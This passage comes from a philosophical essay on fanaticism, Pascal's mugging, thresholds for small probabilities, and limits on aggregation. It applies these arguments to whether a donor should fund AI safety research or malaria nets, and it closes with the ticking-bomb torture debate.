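If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements leaves things better than they were, then the last gamble in the table is better than saving one person for certain. The trades can continue down to any probability above zero, so the argument leads to fanaticism without assuming expected value theory.

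Anyone unwilling to give up a tenth of the chance can take smaller steps. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers ten times as many years in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the probability of getting them. After 50,000 such deals, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

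The argument has two premises. The first, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the benefit always makes up for, whatever the starting probability. The second, transitivity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Most critics of fanaticism would reject Minimal Trade-Offs. They then have to accept that at some point in the chain, no number of extra lives makes up for a slightly lower probability, even though there is no natural place to draw that line. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will consider this a minor drawback.

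Kowalczyk reaches fanaticism about rescues without a chain of steps. In his volcano case, a captain can go to the small island, where he is certain to save one person, or try for the four people on the large island, with a one in three chance of getting through. Suppose nobody knows which of the five is alone on the small island, and each is equally likely to be there. Heading for the small island gives everyone a 1 in 5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Heading for the large one gives everyone 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, so it is the better choice. Kowalczyk adds that the value of a rescue doesn't depend on who is saved, so the large island is still the better choice when the captain knows the names. The same reasoning applies however small the chance of getting through, as long as there are enough people on the large island.

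This argument is hard to answer by dismissing small probabilities, because everyone in the case gets a better chance of staying alive and nobody accepts worse odds in return for a bigger prize. It also applies to the donor with $5,000. If nobody knows whom the nets will save, they give each of 8 billion people a 1 in 8 billion chance of rescue, and research that lowers the probability of extinction by more than that gives everyone a better chance. The break-even figure for people alive today therefore doesn't depend on expected value theory, but it does assume that the right choice stays the same once we know who would be saved. Anyone who thinks the captain owes something to particular people will dispute that. The argument covers only people who would otherwise die, so it doesn't support counting people who might never exist.

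### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson regards the chain as the weakest of his four arguments. The others are about consistency. A critic might say that a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no prize at those odds is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Multiplying the numbers of people in the first comparison by 1,000 gives a choice between a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten trillion and saving 1,000 for certain. The critic's ranking flips, although the odds and the proportions are the same. Wilkinson finds this incoherent, since on his view an extra life is worth the same however many others are at stake.

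The critic can escape by saying that a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit, however large, is never better than a certain good, however trivial. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise the chain of trades would lead back to the conclusion the critic rejects. A chance of saving everyone alive would then be no better than a very slightly higher chance of sparing one person a headache.

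The third argument starts from the premise that what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect where we give money today, since we can't change it. Some ways of rejecting fanaticism directly conflict with this. If there is a limit to the total value of the world, the value of saving more people depends on how close the total already is to that limit, and the total includes the lives of the ancient Egyptians. A donor might therefore need to learn about those lives before choosing a charity.

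Wilkinson shows that uncertainty about the past will change the ranking even if, as a critic may insist, known facts about the past never do. Saving one life for certain adds one life to the world's total value, so it lifts the total to a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life. When the donor's uncertainty about the total is wide enough, so near a miss is even less likely than the long shot lifting the total far above that level. The long shot then gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. This makes it the better option by stochastic dominance, a principle few theorists reject. For example, a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has this effect if its scale (half its width at half its height) is at least v ÷ ε, which is a million lives when the choice is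 between one certain life and a one-in-a-million chance.

The last objection concerns the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which we know even less. In this case, years of digging would tell the donor exactly how much good its history contained. The donor already knows that, whatever the answer, they would then judge the long shot no better than the certain rescue. Yet until the digging is done, stochastic dominance requires them to rank the long shot higher. Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore refuse a judgement that they know they would accept if they learned more.

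Wilkinson grants that we may know enough about ancient Egypt to avoid the worst of the problem. But he cites an argument by Tarsney that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to have this effect, at least for odds as long as one in a billion. If Tarsney is right, a donor who rejects fanaticism would still have to accept many gambles that look fanatical.

### Every view has a severe cost

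Beckstead and Thomas also find fanaticism hard to accept, and they present the problem as a paradox. A theory is reckless if it implies that every trade in the chain is an improvement and that the end is therefore better than the beginning. It is timid if, at some point in the chain, no increase in the benefit can make up for a slight loss of probability. The remaining option is to give up transitivity and hold that every trade is an improvement but the end is not better than the beginning.

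They illustrate the problem with timidity with a raffle. There is a 10% chance that the golden ticket is drawn, which triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. A redesigned mechanism would save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of failing, in which case it would save 999. That is surely an improvement. A second redesign would save 100,000 people normally and 998 when it fails, and further redesigns follow the same pattern. After 1,000 rounds, the mechanism normally saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A theory that is timid at this point implies that the final mechanism is no better than the original. It therefore also implies that at least one redesign was not an improvement, even though each multiplied the benefit by ten and risked at most one more life.

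Recklessness has a stranger implication. If it is true, we can choose a list of prizes such that a half chance of the first is better than some fixed good, a quarter chance of the second is better than a guarantee of the first, a one-in-eight chance of the third is better than a guarantee of the second, and so on without end. A single gamble offering all these prizes at those odds is then better than every one of its possible results. Whatever people won, they would gladly trade it for another go, although another go can only produce something from the same list. The timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine don't have this problem.

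A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. If its people are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it, even though they could have built a utopia. A reckless person today might still act sensibly, but for odd reasons. Their main reason not to smoke, for example, would be that living longer gives science more time to discover how to make their life infinitely good.

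Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, though they think it fair for readers to take that option more seriously after seeing the problems with the others. They also show that being unsure which moral theory is true does not necessarily protect a person from recklessness. If the person handles that uncertainty with expected utility, as some philosophers recommend, then giving any credence at all to a reckless theory will make their preferences reckless. One could take this as a reason to be reckless or to handle moral uncertainty in some other way.

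### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case against fanaticism comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. In the passage that LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is incomparably larger.

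Yudkowsky argues that the number of victims in a threat can grow far faster than the threat's probability shrinks. Formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is, but a gigantic number can be written in a few symbols. Someone who maximises expected value therefore has to pay.

Bostrom's version is a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. Hájek and Jackson retell it in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so handing over the wallet has an expected value of 100 happy days, and he hands it over. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* adds that the same reasoning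 applies without a mugger. Any stranger in a crowd might reward a gift just as lavishly, but might also punish it, and nobody knows what the overall expected value is.

Some philosophers think these possibilities cancel, because for every mugger who rewards payment we can imagine another who rewards refusal. But they are very unlikely to cancel exactly, since a promise is presumably at least slight evidence that the person will keep it. Another reply is that the probability we assign should fall as fast as the promised benefit rises. A follow-up post, *Pascal’s Muggle*, explains the problem with this. Suppose a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and you give this a probability of less than one in a googolplex. If he then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears, you should apparently keep believing that he is a fraud, since no evidence you could collect would outweigh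 such a low starting probability.

Kowalczyk thinks our reluctance to pay may be reasonable even if fanaticism is true. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. The expected number saved is 1.25, so the donation seems better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the true expected number could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25. That explains the unease, but it doesn't justify keeping the money, because the best estimate is still 1.25.

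In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that we may ignore the mugger's offer because it is outlandish, not because it is improbable. He calls an outcome outlandish if it could happen only under a theory in which we have scarcely any confidence. He compares the mugger's offer with one from a warlord who holds medicine that would save millions of children. For some pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay her, but he would ignore a man who promised to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles would be freak weather, whereas working magic would overturn our understanding of the world. His proposal handles both cases well, but it still raises a question about probability, because someone has to decide how little confidence counts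 as scarcely any.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler rule is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who faces the same gamble many times, since the results average out, but we live only once, and not long enough for one-in-a-trillion gambles to average out. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if all of them maximise expected value, even very long shots will eventually succeed. That seems right for medical research, where many teams work on many diseases, but it is less convincing for human extinction, which can happen only once.

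Nobody has found a good place for the threshold. Setting it as high as one in a million rules out precautions that sensible people take. If it is as low as 1 in 10³⁰, Pascal would still have to hand over his wallet, since he gives the mugger's promise a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, wherever the threshold lies, saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under it would be no better than saving one life with a probability just over it.

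Ignoring outcomes with probabilities below a threshold also requires deciding what counts as a single outcome. A half chance of ten more happy years is obviously worth having. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, and if we ignore each of them, we ignore the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking a gamble's results from worst to best and discounting only the extremes at either end, whatever they contain. Their method still leaves an abrupt change at the threshold.

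The rule does worst when many small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and each press of a button pays a dollar but has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people. Someone following the rule ignores the danger and presses. After a million presses, the chance of having caused the disaster is 39%. Hájek and Jackson report a related argument by Petra Kosonen that a person who discounts small probabilities will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

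The natural fix is to apply the threshold to a series of acts as a whole rather than to each act, which makes a million presses clearly unacceptable. But a donor who reasons this way about the button should do the same for a gift to AI research, and ask what all such gifts achieve together.

### A ceiling on value

If the value of saving lives levels off as the numbers grow, then beyond some point no number of lives is large enough to make up for worse odds, whatever the mugger promises. This is a more principled solution than a threshold because it gives a reason to refuse the later trades in the chain, where the extra lives add less and less value.

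A ceiling on how good things can be still has odd consequences outside muggings. Suppose ten billion extra happy years would bring a person very close to the ceiling, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas observe that the ceiling favours the first bet, because the extra happy years would count for less than the extra second of misery. A limit on how bad things can be is even harder to believe, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

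Even if there is a ceiling on how good the world can be, a long shot can still be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was as happy as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was happy, the world is already close to the ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

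Whether a ceiling on value affects a donor's choice between bed nets and AI research depends on how high the ceiling is. One that starts to take effect at around 10²⁰ lives would keep the payoff in Dyson's Wager from outweighing a certain life, but it would not change Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives. To affect a calculation that counts only people alive today, the ceiling would have to make 8 billion deaths much less than 8 billion times as bad as one, and few of the people who find the mugger's offer ridiculous would accept that.

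### Is AI risk a long shot?

People who compare AI risk with Pascal's mugging may mean either of two probabilities. The first is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that most people who work on AI safety don't think this probability is tiny, and the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put it at 10%. The post adds that we routinely guard and insure against one-in-a-million risks. Kaczmarek's rule doesn't justify ignoring the danger either, since an AI catastrophe requires no magic and fits the picture of the world that many informed people already have. Thorstad argues that these people are wrong, but his disagreement with them is about the evidence.

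The other probability is the chance that one donation makes the difference, which is tiny. Based on the guesses used earlier, $5,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by between 1 in 20 billion and 1 in 200 million. These figures are small even if the risk itself is high, so citing the size of the risk doesn't answer a worry about the size of the effect.

But a small individual effect doesn't by itself make an act fanatical. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes with voting. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million people. Then the vote is worth $5,000 to the country in expectation, a good return on an hour. Few people would call it fanatical to cast that vote, or to buy a $6 bed net, which has roughly a 1 in 830 chance of saving a life.

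The comparison with voting supports the donor by showing that a very small probability can be worth acting on, but it doesn't show how much we should give up for one. We can estimate from past elections how often the result is close, but we have no comparable record of how often research averts a catastrophe. All the money in AI safety might also achieve nothing, whereas the votes together are certain to decide the election. Voting takes only an hour, while the donor gives up the chance to save a child's life.

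Ambitious research is a closer match. A funder who backs 100 independent projects, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one success, so it is reasonable to support projects that will probably fail. But AI safety projects are not independent in this way. They will all be unnecessary if the danger is imaginary, and they will all fail if controlling a superhuman system is impossible, so a donor can't protect against either possibility by spreading money among them. A donor to AI safety may also never know whether there was a catastrophe to prevent, whereas medical funders find out which projects worked.

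The case for reducing existential risk most resembles a mugging when it relies on astronomical numbers of future people. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour has the mugger ask for a drink in a pub and argue, from plausible claims about the long-term future, that buying it has a minute chance of affecting the fate of humanity. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives in expectation, and almost any action might have a chance that good. A donor persuaded by these numbers therefore needs a reason to fund researchers rather than buy strangers drinks. The obvious reason is that the research is far more likely to help, but a donor who gives that reason has to defend an estimate of how likely.

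Whether AI research is a long shot in the troubling sense depends on what the whole effort can achieve. If $10 billion lowers the risk by a percentage point, as the more hopeful guesses suggest, the work resembles ordinary insurance, and a person can reject fanaticism and still pay for it. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, a percentage point costs $1 trillion, so a billion dollars has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is small but still ten times better than one in a million, and a rule that ignored chances this small would also exclude many everyday safety measures.

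## Does one person's claim to rescue resist being outweighed?

A donor can accept that AI research does more good in expectation than bed nets and still think it wrong to fund the research and let a child die. Many moral philosophers hold that what we ought to do can differ from what would have the best results. Some of them think that the child has a stronger claim to help than anyone who would gain from the research, and that many weak claims do not add up to a strong one.

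The dispute is about aggregation, which means adding up benefits to different people so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, introduces the dispute with a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers late. Intuitively, she must pull it, however many passengers there are.

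On full aggregation, small harms add up without limit, so the bystander should let the man die if the train carries enough passengers. Without aggregation, she compares his loss with each passenger's separately, so she should always save him. Limited aggregation also implies that she should save him, because a delay is too trivial to count against a death, but it does add up losses that come close enough to his. If she had to choose between saving the man and saving ten other people from paralysis in all four limbs, limited aggregation could support saving the ten, while a view with no aggregation would still require saving the man.

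Sceptics about aggregation have reasons beyond the intuition about the train. Nobody suffers the sum of the delays, since each passenger is merely late. It also seems disrespectful to tell the man that other people's appointments mattered more than his life. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, replies that the separateness of people supports aggregation. If each person matters independently, he argues, five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. That is persuasive when everyone faces the same harm, but the sceptics mostly worry about cases where the harms are very unequal.

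The best-known theory that restricts aggregation is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. It says that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object only on their own behalf, and they may not pool their objections. Roughly, we should compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest. Numbers can still matter. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or two others from drowning. Scanlon argues that a rescuer who saves the one treats the case as if only one person were on the other side, and that the additional person can object to this.

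### A child against eight billion people

Suppose a child in hospital has a 50% chance of dying of malaria, and a $5,000 treatment would remove the danger. Spending the same money on AI research would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in a billion, which is within the range of the guesses used earlier. In expectation, the treatment saves half a life and the research saves eight lives.

Full aggregation therefore favours the research by sixteen to one. Without aggregation, the child should clearly be saved, because the child's risk falls 500 million times as much as anyone else's. Counting future people doesn't change this. If another 10¹⁴ people each gained a one-in-a-billion chance of life, there would be far more claims in favour of the research, but no stronger ones.

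Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether a one-in-a-billion risk is serious enough to count against a risk of 50%. Curran proposes a test based on the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person would be allowed to avoid the smaller harm rather than spare someone else the larger one. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he would clearly be wrong not to cross. His risk therefore fails the test, and so would a risk of one in a billion.

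The test concerns what one person may refuse, but the research would benefit eight billion people. By the reasoning of Kowalczyk's volcano case, if nobody knew who the sick child was, the research would improve each person's chance of survival sixteen times as much as the treatment would. An opponent of aggregation can reply that the hospital does know who the child is and must justify its decision to that child.

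### Before or after the outcome

These comparisons measure people's claims *ex ante*, by how an act changes each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. The alternative is to measure them *ex post*, by the harm someone will have suffered once the outcome is known, whoever that person turns out to be.

Curran shows the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. *Ex ante*, Bernard has the strongest claim, since he faces near-certain death while each of the others faces a 1 in 5 risk. *Ex post*, there is one death on each side, so neither side has the stronger claim.

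Both ways of judging have awkward results. Mass vaccination improves everyone's prospects but will seriously harm a few people, who seem to have a strong complaint *ex post*. But suppose a polluted water supply is certain to kill 1,000 of a city's ten million people, and nobody knows which. *Ex ante*, each resident faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so someone who rejects aggregation would cure one known patient instead of cleaning the water, even though *ex post* this means 1,000 deaths instead of one.

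Judging by the water supply example, the *ex post* view might still support funding AI research, because a catastrophe would certainly have victims even if nobody can name them. Curran argues that it usually won't. In the paper's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten dying patients, almost certainly saving them all, or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The research would cut the risk of a fatal catastrophe from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million, saving 50 people in expectation.

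If each person ran a separate risk, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could then tell the patients that he was saving more people elsewhere. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. His money has a 1 in 2 million chance of saving all 100 million people, and otherwise it saves no one. Each person's complaint of death must therefore be discounted to one two-millionth of its full strength, and Arthur has no reason to expect that anyone will die because he helped the patients. Curran concludes that, on either view, Arthur must treat the patients unless he accepts full aggregation.

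This means that, for a given expected number of deaths, preventing a disaster matters less the more people it would kill at once. Many people would say the opposite. Curran accepts the result because, on this view, expected numbers matter only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen. Curran's later journal article, *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), clarifies that the argument concerns what we owe to others, and leaves open whether we have self-interested reasons to prevent a catastrophe.

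### Nets save statistical lives too

The child in hospital is an identified person, but a bed net donor almost always saves a statistical life, meaning that nobody can tell which child was saved. If one child sleeps under each of the 830 nets that $5,000 buys, the average child's risk of death falls by about 1 in 830. Judged *ex ante*, the strength of the claim depends on how much the donor knows about who will benefit.

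| Whom the $5,000 would help | Fall in each person's risk | Compared with a fall of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| The child in hospital | 1 in 2 | 500 million times as large |
| 830 children who receive nets | 1 in 830 | 1.2 million times as large |
| One person, who could be anyone on Earth | 1 in 8 billion | one-eighth as large |

The middle row describes a real donor's position. A child's claim to a net is over 400 times weaker than the claim of the child in hospital, but much stronger than anyone's claim to the research. Nets also do well *ex post*, because the children's risks are largely separate. $5,000 worth of nets has a 63% chance of saving at least one life, and $50,000 worth is almost certain to save at least one.

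A thought experiment in which the donor lets a particular child die therefore exaggerates what a real donor gives up. It is persuasive partly because we imagine having to explain the decision to someone who will otherwise die, and no child who might receive a net is known to be in that position. The donor would have to explain to each child's parents a missed reduction of about 1 in 830 in the child's risk of death.

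*If contractualism, then AMF*, by Rethink Priorities, which researches how to do the most good, gives the fullest argument that contractualism still favours nets. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. The argument assumes the *ex ante* view and has three steps. First, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms before any number of trivial ones. Second, they should likewise put large reductions in a few people's risk of death before tiny reductions in any number of people's. Third, nets reduce some people's risk by far more than work on extinction reduces anyone's.

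The argument may prove too much, because it also seems to count against buying bed nets. In one of its examples, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Rethink Priorities thinks the rescuer should probably help Amy, although helping the others would save two people in expectation and helping Amy would save only 0.5. A bed net removes a risk only about an eighth as large as the 1% in this example. Anyone who agrees about Amy should therefore presumably pay for a dying patient's treatment before buying nets, even if the same money spent on nets would save several children.

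Rethink Priorities also concedes that even contractualism would favour AI research if the danger to people alive now were high enough and the money reduced it enough. It doubts that most people's estimates are that favourable, and notes that people commonly assume efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by 1 in 10,000.

Much then depends on the size of the gift. Doubling the money for nets protects twice as many children but gives each child no more protection, while doubling the money for research might double the reduction in everyone's risk. On the hopeful guess that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, each living person's chance of survival rises by 1 in 1,000. A child in a malarial region would gain almost as much from the research as from a net. With $2 billion, if the effect doubled, everyone would gain more from the research than the average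 child gains from a net, and funding the research would be the better choice even without aggregation. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, reaching that point would take about $120 billion.

So a contractualist has to decide whether to judge a single $5,000 gift or everything that donors give to the cause. Scanlon's theory tests principles, which many people may act on, and that is some reason to judge the total. But a donor who knows that others won't follow can fairly reply that only the $5,000 needs justifying.

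### Whose losses count?

Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today. Someone with a person-affecting view, who doesn't think creating happy people is good in itself, may reject that assumption. One can accept such a view without accepting aggregation, or the reverse, because the view is about whose losses count and not how losses combine.

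Someone who combines a person-affecting view with full aggregation can still have a strong reason to fund AI safety, depending on the earlier calculations for the 8 billion people alive today. The date of the catastrophe then matters a great deal, because preventing one in 2150 would save almost no one alive today.

Some losses in the distant future might count as well. Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, the idea that we have no reason to create a person just because they would be happy, but do have a reason not to create a person who would be miserable. On this view, saving humanity from extinction is much less valuable, but we still have a strong reason to prevent the future Greaves and MacAskill describe, in which AI fills the galaxy with minds whose lives go badly.

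Lasting rule by a dictator is a harder case. Many people under the regime might have lives that are worth living but much worse than life in a free society. Yet if the regime had never come to power, different people would have met and had different children. Most of the regime's subjects would never have existed, so it is unclear whom it has made worse off. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call this the non-identity problem.

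Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born. If the non-identity problem meant we had no duties to such people, governments would have far less reason to fight climate change, which seems plainly wrong. This is a good argument for caring how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but it doesn't show that we must ensure they exist. Someone could accept a duty to leave a habitable planet to any descendants we have, and still think that having no descendants would be no loss to future people.

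Contractualism has particular difficulty with future individuals. Rethink Priorities observes that any given possible person is extremely unlikely to be born, since that requires one particular sperm to meet one particular egg, so even if we count that person's claim to our help, it amounts to almost nothing. Rethink Priorities also rejects the alternative of justifying our conduct to future people as a group, whoever they may be, because contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and most people don't care about justifying themselves to strangers in the far future. That seems a weak reason to dismiss the strangers' claims, since people's indifference might be a moral failing.

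### Do duties give way when the stakes are high?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion holds even if we don't always have to do the most good. They allow that we may have a right to favour ourselves and our families, and that there may be things, such as torture, that we must never do. But when the stakes are enormous, they say, minor personal rights are outweighed, and we ought to choose one of the best options unless it involves doing something seriously wrong. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries and even accept serious risks to their lives. A donor who gives to AI research instead of nets breaks no promise, harms nobody as a means to an end and spends no more.

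This is persuasive against someone who merely feels entitled to support a favourite charity. It is less persuasive against an opponent of aggregation, who will say that the stakes are high only when we add up very small benefits to a very large number of people. Greaves and MacAskill answer with examples in which such benefits do seem to create duties: a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon emissions. Each choice makes only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet in at least some of these cases the duty is clear.

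They concede in a footnote that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives. That matters for Arthur's patients or the child in hospital, but less for nets, whose beneficiaries are also statistical. A more important difference is that the soldier and the voter bear the burden themselves. When a donor funds AI research instead of nets, most of the burden falls on children who go without nets and have not agreed to it.

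### The volcano above the city

Opponents of aggregation also have trouble explaining why governments should spend money on public safety. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could cure Donald, who has a fatal illness and lives far away. The project would save 5,000 people in expectation, but it would reduce each resident's risk by only 1 in 2,000, so contractualism apparently implies that the government should cure Donald. Curran agrees that this conclusion would be very hard to accept.

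Curran's first defence is to judge whole programmes. A country that prepares for floods, earthquakes and eruptions in many places can expect to save lives somewhere, even though most of its projects will never be needed. It can justify the programme to Donald by pointing to people who would die without it. Curran doubts this works for AI, because each project changes the odds so little that it would take an impractical number of them to be nearly sure of saving anyone.

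The defence is incomplete even for volcanoes. If a programme has a 70% chance of saving lives, each complaint is still weaker than Donald's, and a strict contractualist would have to cancel the programme. A useless project could also be justified as part of a successful programme, because the programme as a whole would still save lives. Curran therefore adds another difference between natural disasters and AI. Evacuation plans and earthquake-proof buildings reliably work. A single project may save no one only because the disaster may not come, and over a long enough period it probably will. With AI, we don't know whether our efforts would work even if the danger is real, and waiting longer doesn't make them more likely to succeed.

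That is a real difference between building codes and AI research today, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and some project would certainly prevent it. The project would cut each person's risk of death by 10 percentage points, which is still less than the near-certain death of one patient. On a view with no aggregation, we should therefore cure the patient and leave 8 billion people in danger. This seems a decisive objection to the strictest views.

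Limited aggregation gives a more believable answer. Harry must accept a tiny risk of death to save the choking child, but a person may surely refuse a 10% risk, or even a 1% risk, to save a stranger. Risks of that size pass Curran's test, and billions of them together can outweigh one death. If $10 billion lowers the risk from AI by a percentage point, which is a hopeful guess, a government could justify spending that much on AI safety, while a donor with $5,000 might still have to pay to treat the child in hospital.

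Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks the conflict is too deep for longtermists to solve by adjusting their own view, and that they should instead argue against limits on aggregation. In an interview about his thesis, *Evaluating Strong Longtermism*, he also suggests, very tentatively, that strong longtermism might guide public institutions without telling individuals how to live. A person could then give $5,000 to a malaria charity and vote for a government that spends billions on AI safety. He says the idea still needs a lot of development and faces some big objections. Curran raises a bleaker possibility, that no consistent moral theory can support both saving the man on the track and dealing with catastrophic risks.

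## What can an artificial choice teach about real ones?

In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky advises readers to imagine that they really had to choose, even if they believe the author is wrong about why the choice exists. He thinks we easily confuse what we value with what we believe about the world, and an artificial case can separate them. People who hear about the donor with $5,000 often answer that such a choice never comes up, or that a sensible person would find a way to do both, which is the kind of answer Karnofsky advises against.

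Suppose two donors buy bed nets. One thinks AI research is useless. The other thinks it might well work, but would never give up a child's life for a slim chance of averting a catastrophe. Their gifts are identical, so we can't tell the donors apart by what they give. If we ask both to suppose that the research lowers the risk by a known amount, the first donor may switch and the second will not.

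Karnofsky's essay, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself, contains a choice much like the donor's. Someone could either prevent 10,000 untimely deaths today or lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. The utilitarian expects 10¹⁶ future people, the same number as Bostrom, so the second option would help 100 million of them in expectation. The utilitarian says that anyone who prefers to save the 10,000 is counting people alive today more than 10,000 times as much as future people.

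The non-utilitarian then loses most of the exchanges about imaginary populations of different sizes. He ends by saying that the case would do well in a philosophy seminar, but that he feels he has been talked into seeing no alternative. He adds that he doesn't need a consistent theory of population to give money away. Karnofsky has a lot of sympathy for both speakers. He writes that if these were the only arguments for reducing existential risk, he would spend a chunk of $1 billion on it, but probably not most of the money. He cares about AI mainly because he thinks the risk is very large and neglected, which would matter even if far fewer lives were at stake.

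So Karnofsky does not go directly from the verdict in a thought experiment to an instruction for donors. His defence works against someone who refuses to say which option is better, but not against someone who answers and then denies that the answer settles where to send a real $5,000.

### The ticking bomb

The best-developed version of that denial comes from the debate about torture. In the ticking-bomb case, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, where it will soon kill thousands of people. He knows where it is, and only torture will make him talk in time. Many people who abhor torture feel that it would be right in this case. The Prindle Institute (2022) notes that former British prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May invoked ticking bombs in evidence to a parliamentary committee, in defence of possibly authorising torture.

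In 1978 the philosopher Henry Shue allowed that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like this one, though he warned that artificial cases make bad ethics. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) he argues that the example misleads in two ways. The first, which he calls idealisation, is to add helpful features that real cases lack: the police have the right man, he tells them the truth promptly, and nothing like it will happen again. The second, which he calls abstraction, is to leave out unwelcome features that real cases have. Torturers need training and practice to get accurate information quickly, so a state that wants them ready for the one justified case has to maintain an institution of torture, and such institutions spread.

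The legal philosopher David Luban presses the point about certainty. Officials do not know that there is a bomb, that their prisoner planted it or that he will talk. Suppose they are 80% sure that a bomb exists, 50% sure that, if so, this prisoner knows where it is, and think that torture would get the truth out of a prisoner who knows in one case out of five. The chance of finding the bomb is then

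0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08,

so officials who act on such evidence will torture about twelve people for every bomb they find, and more than half of those people will have nothing to tell. Some of us might still approve, but we would be approving of something very different from the original example. Luban also looked into three supposedly real ticking bombs and found them disputed at best, and at worst urban legends.

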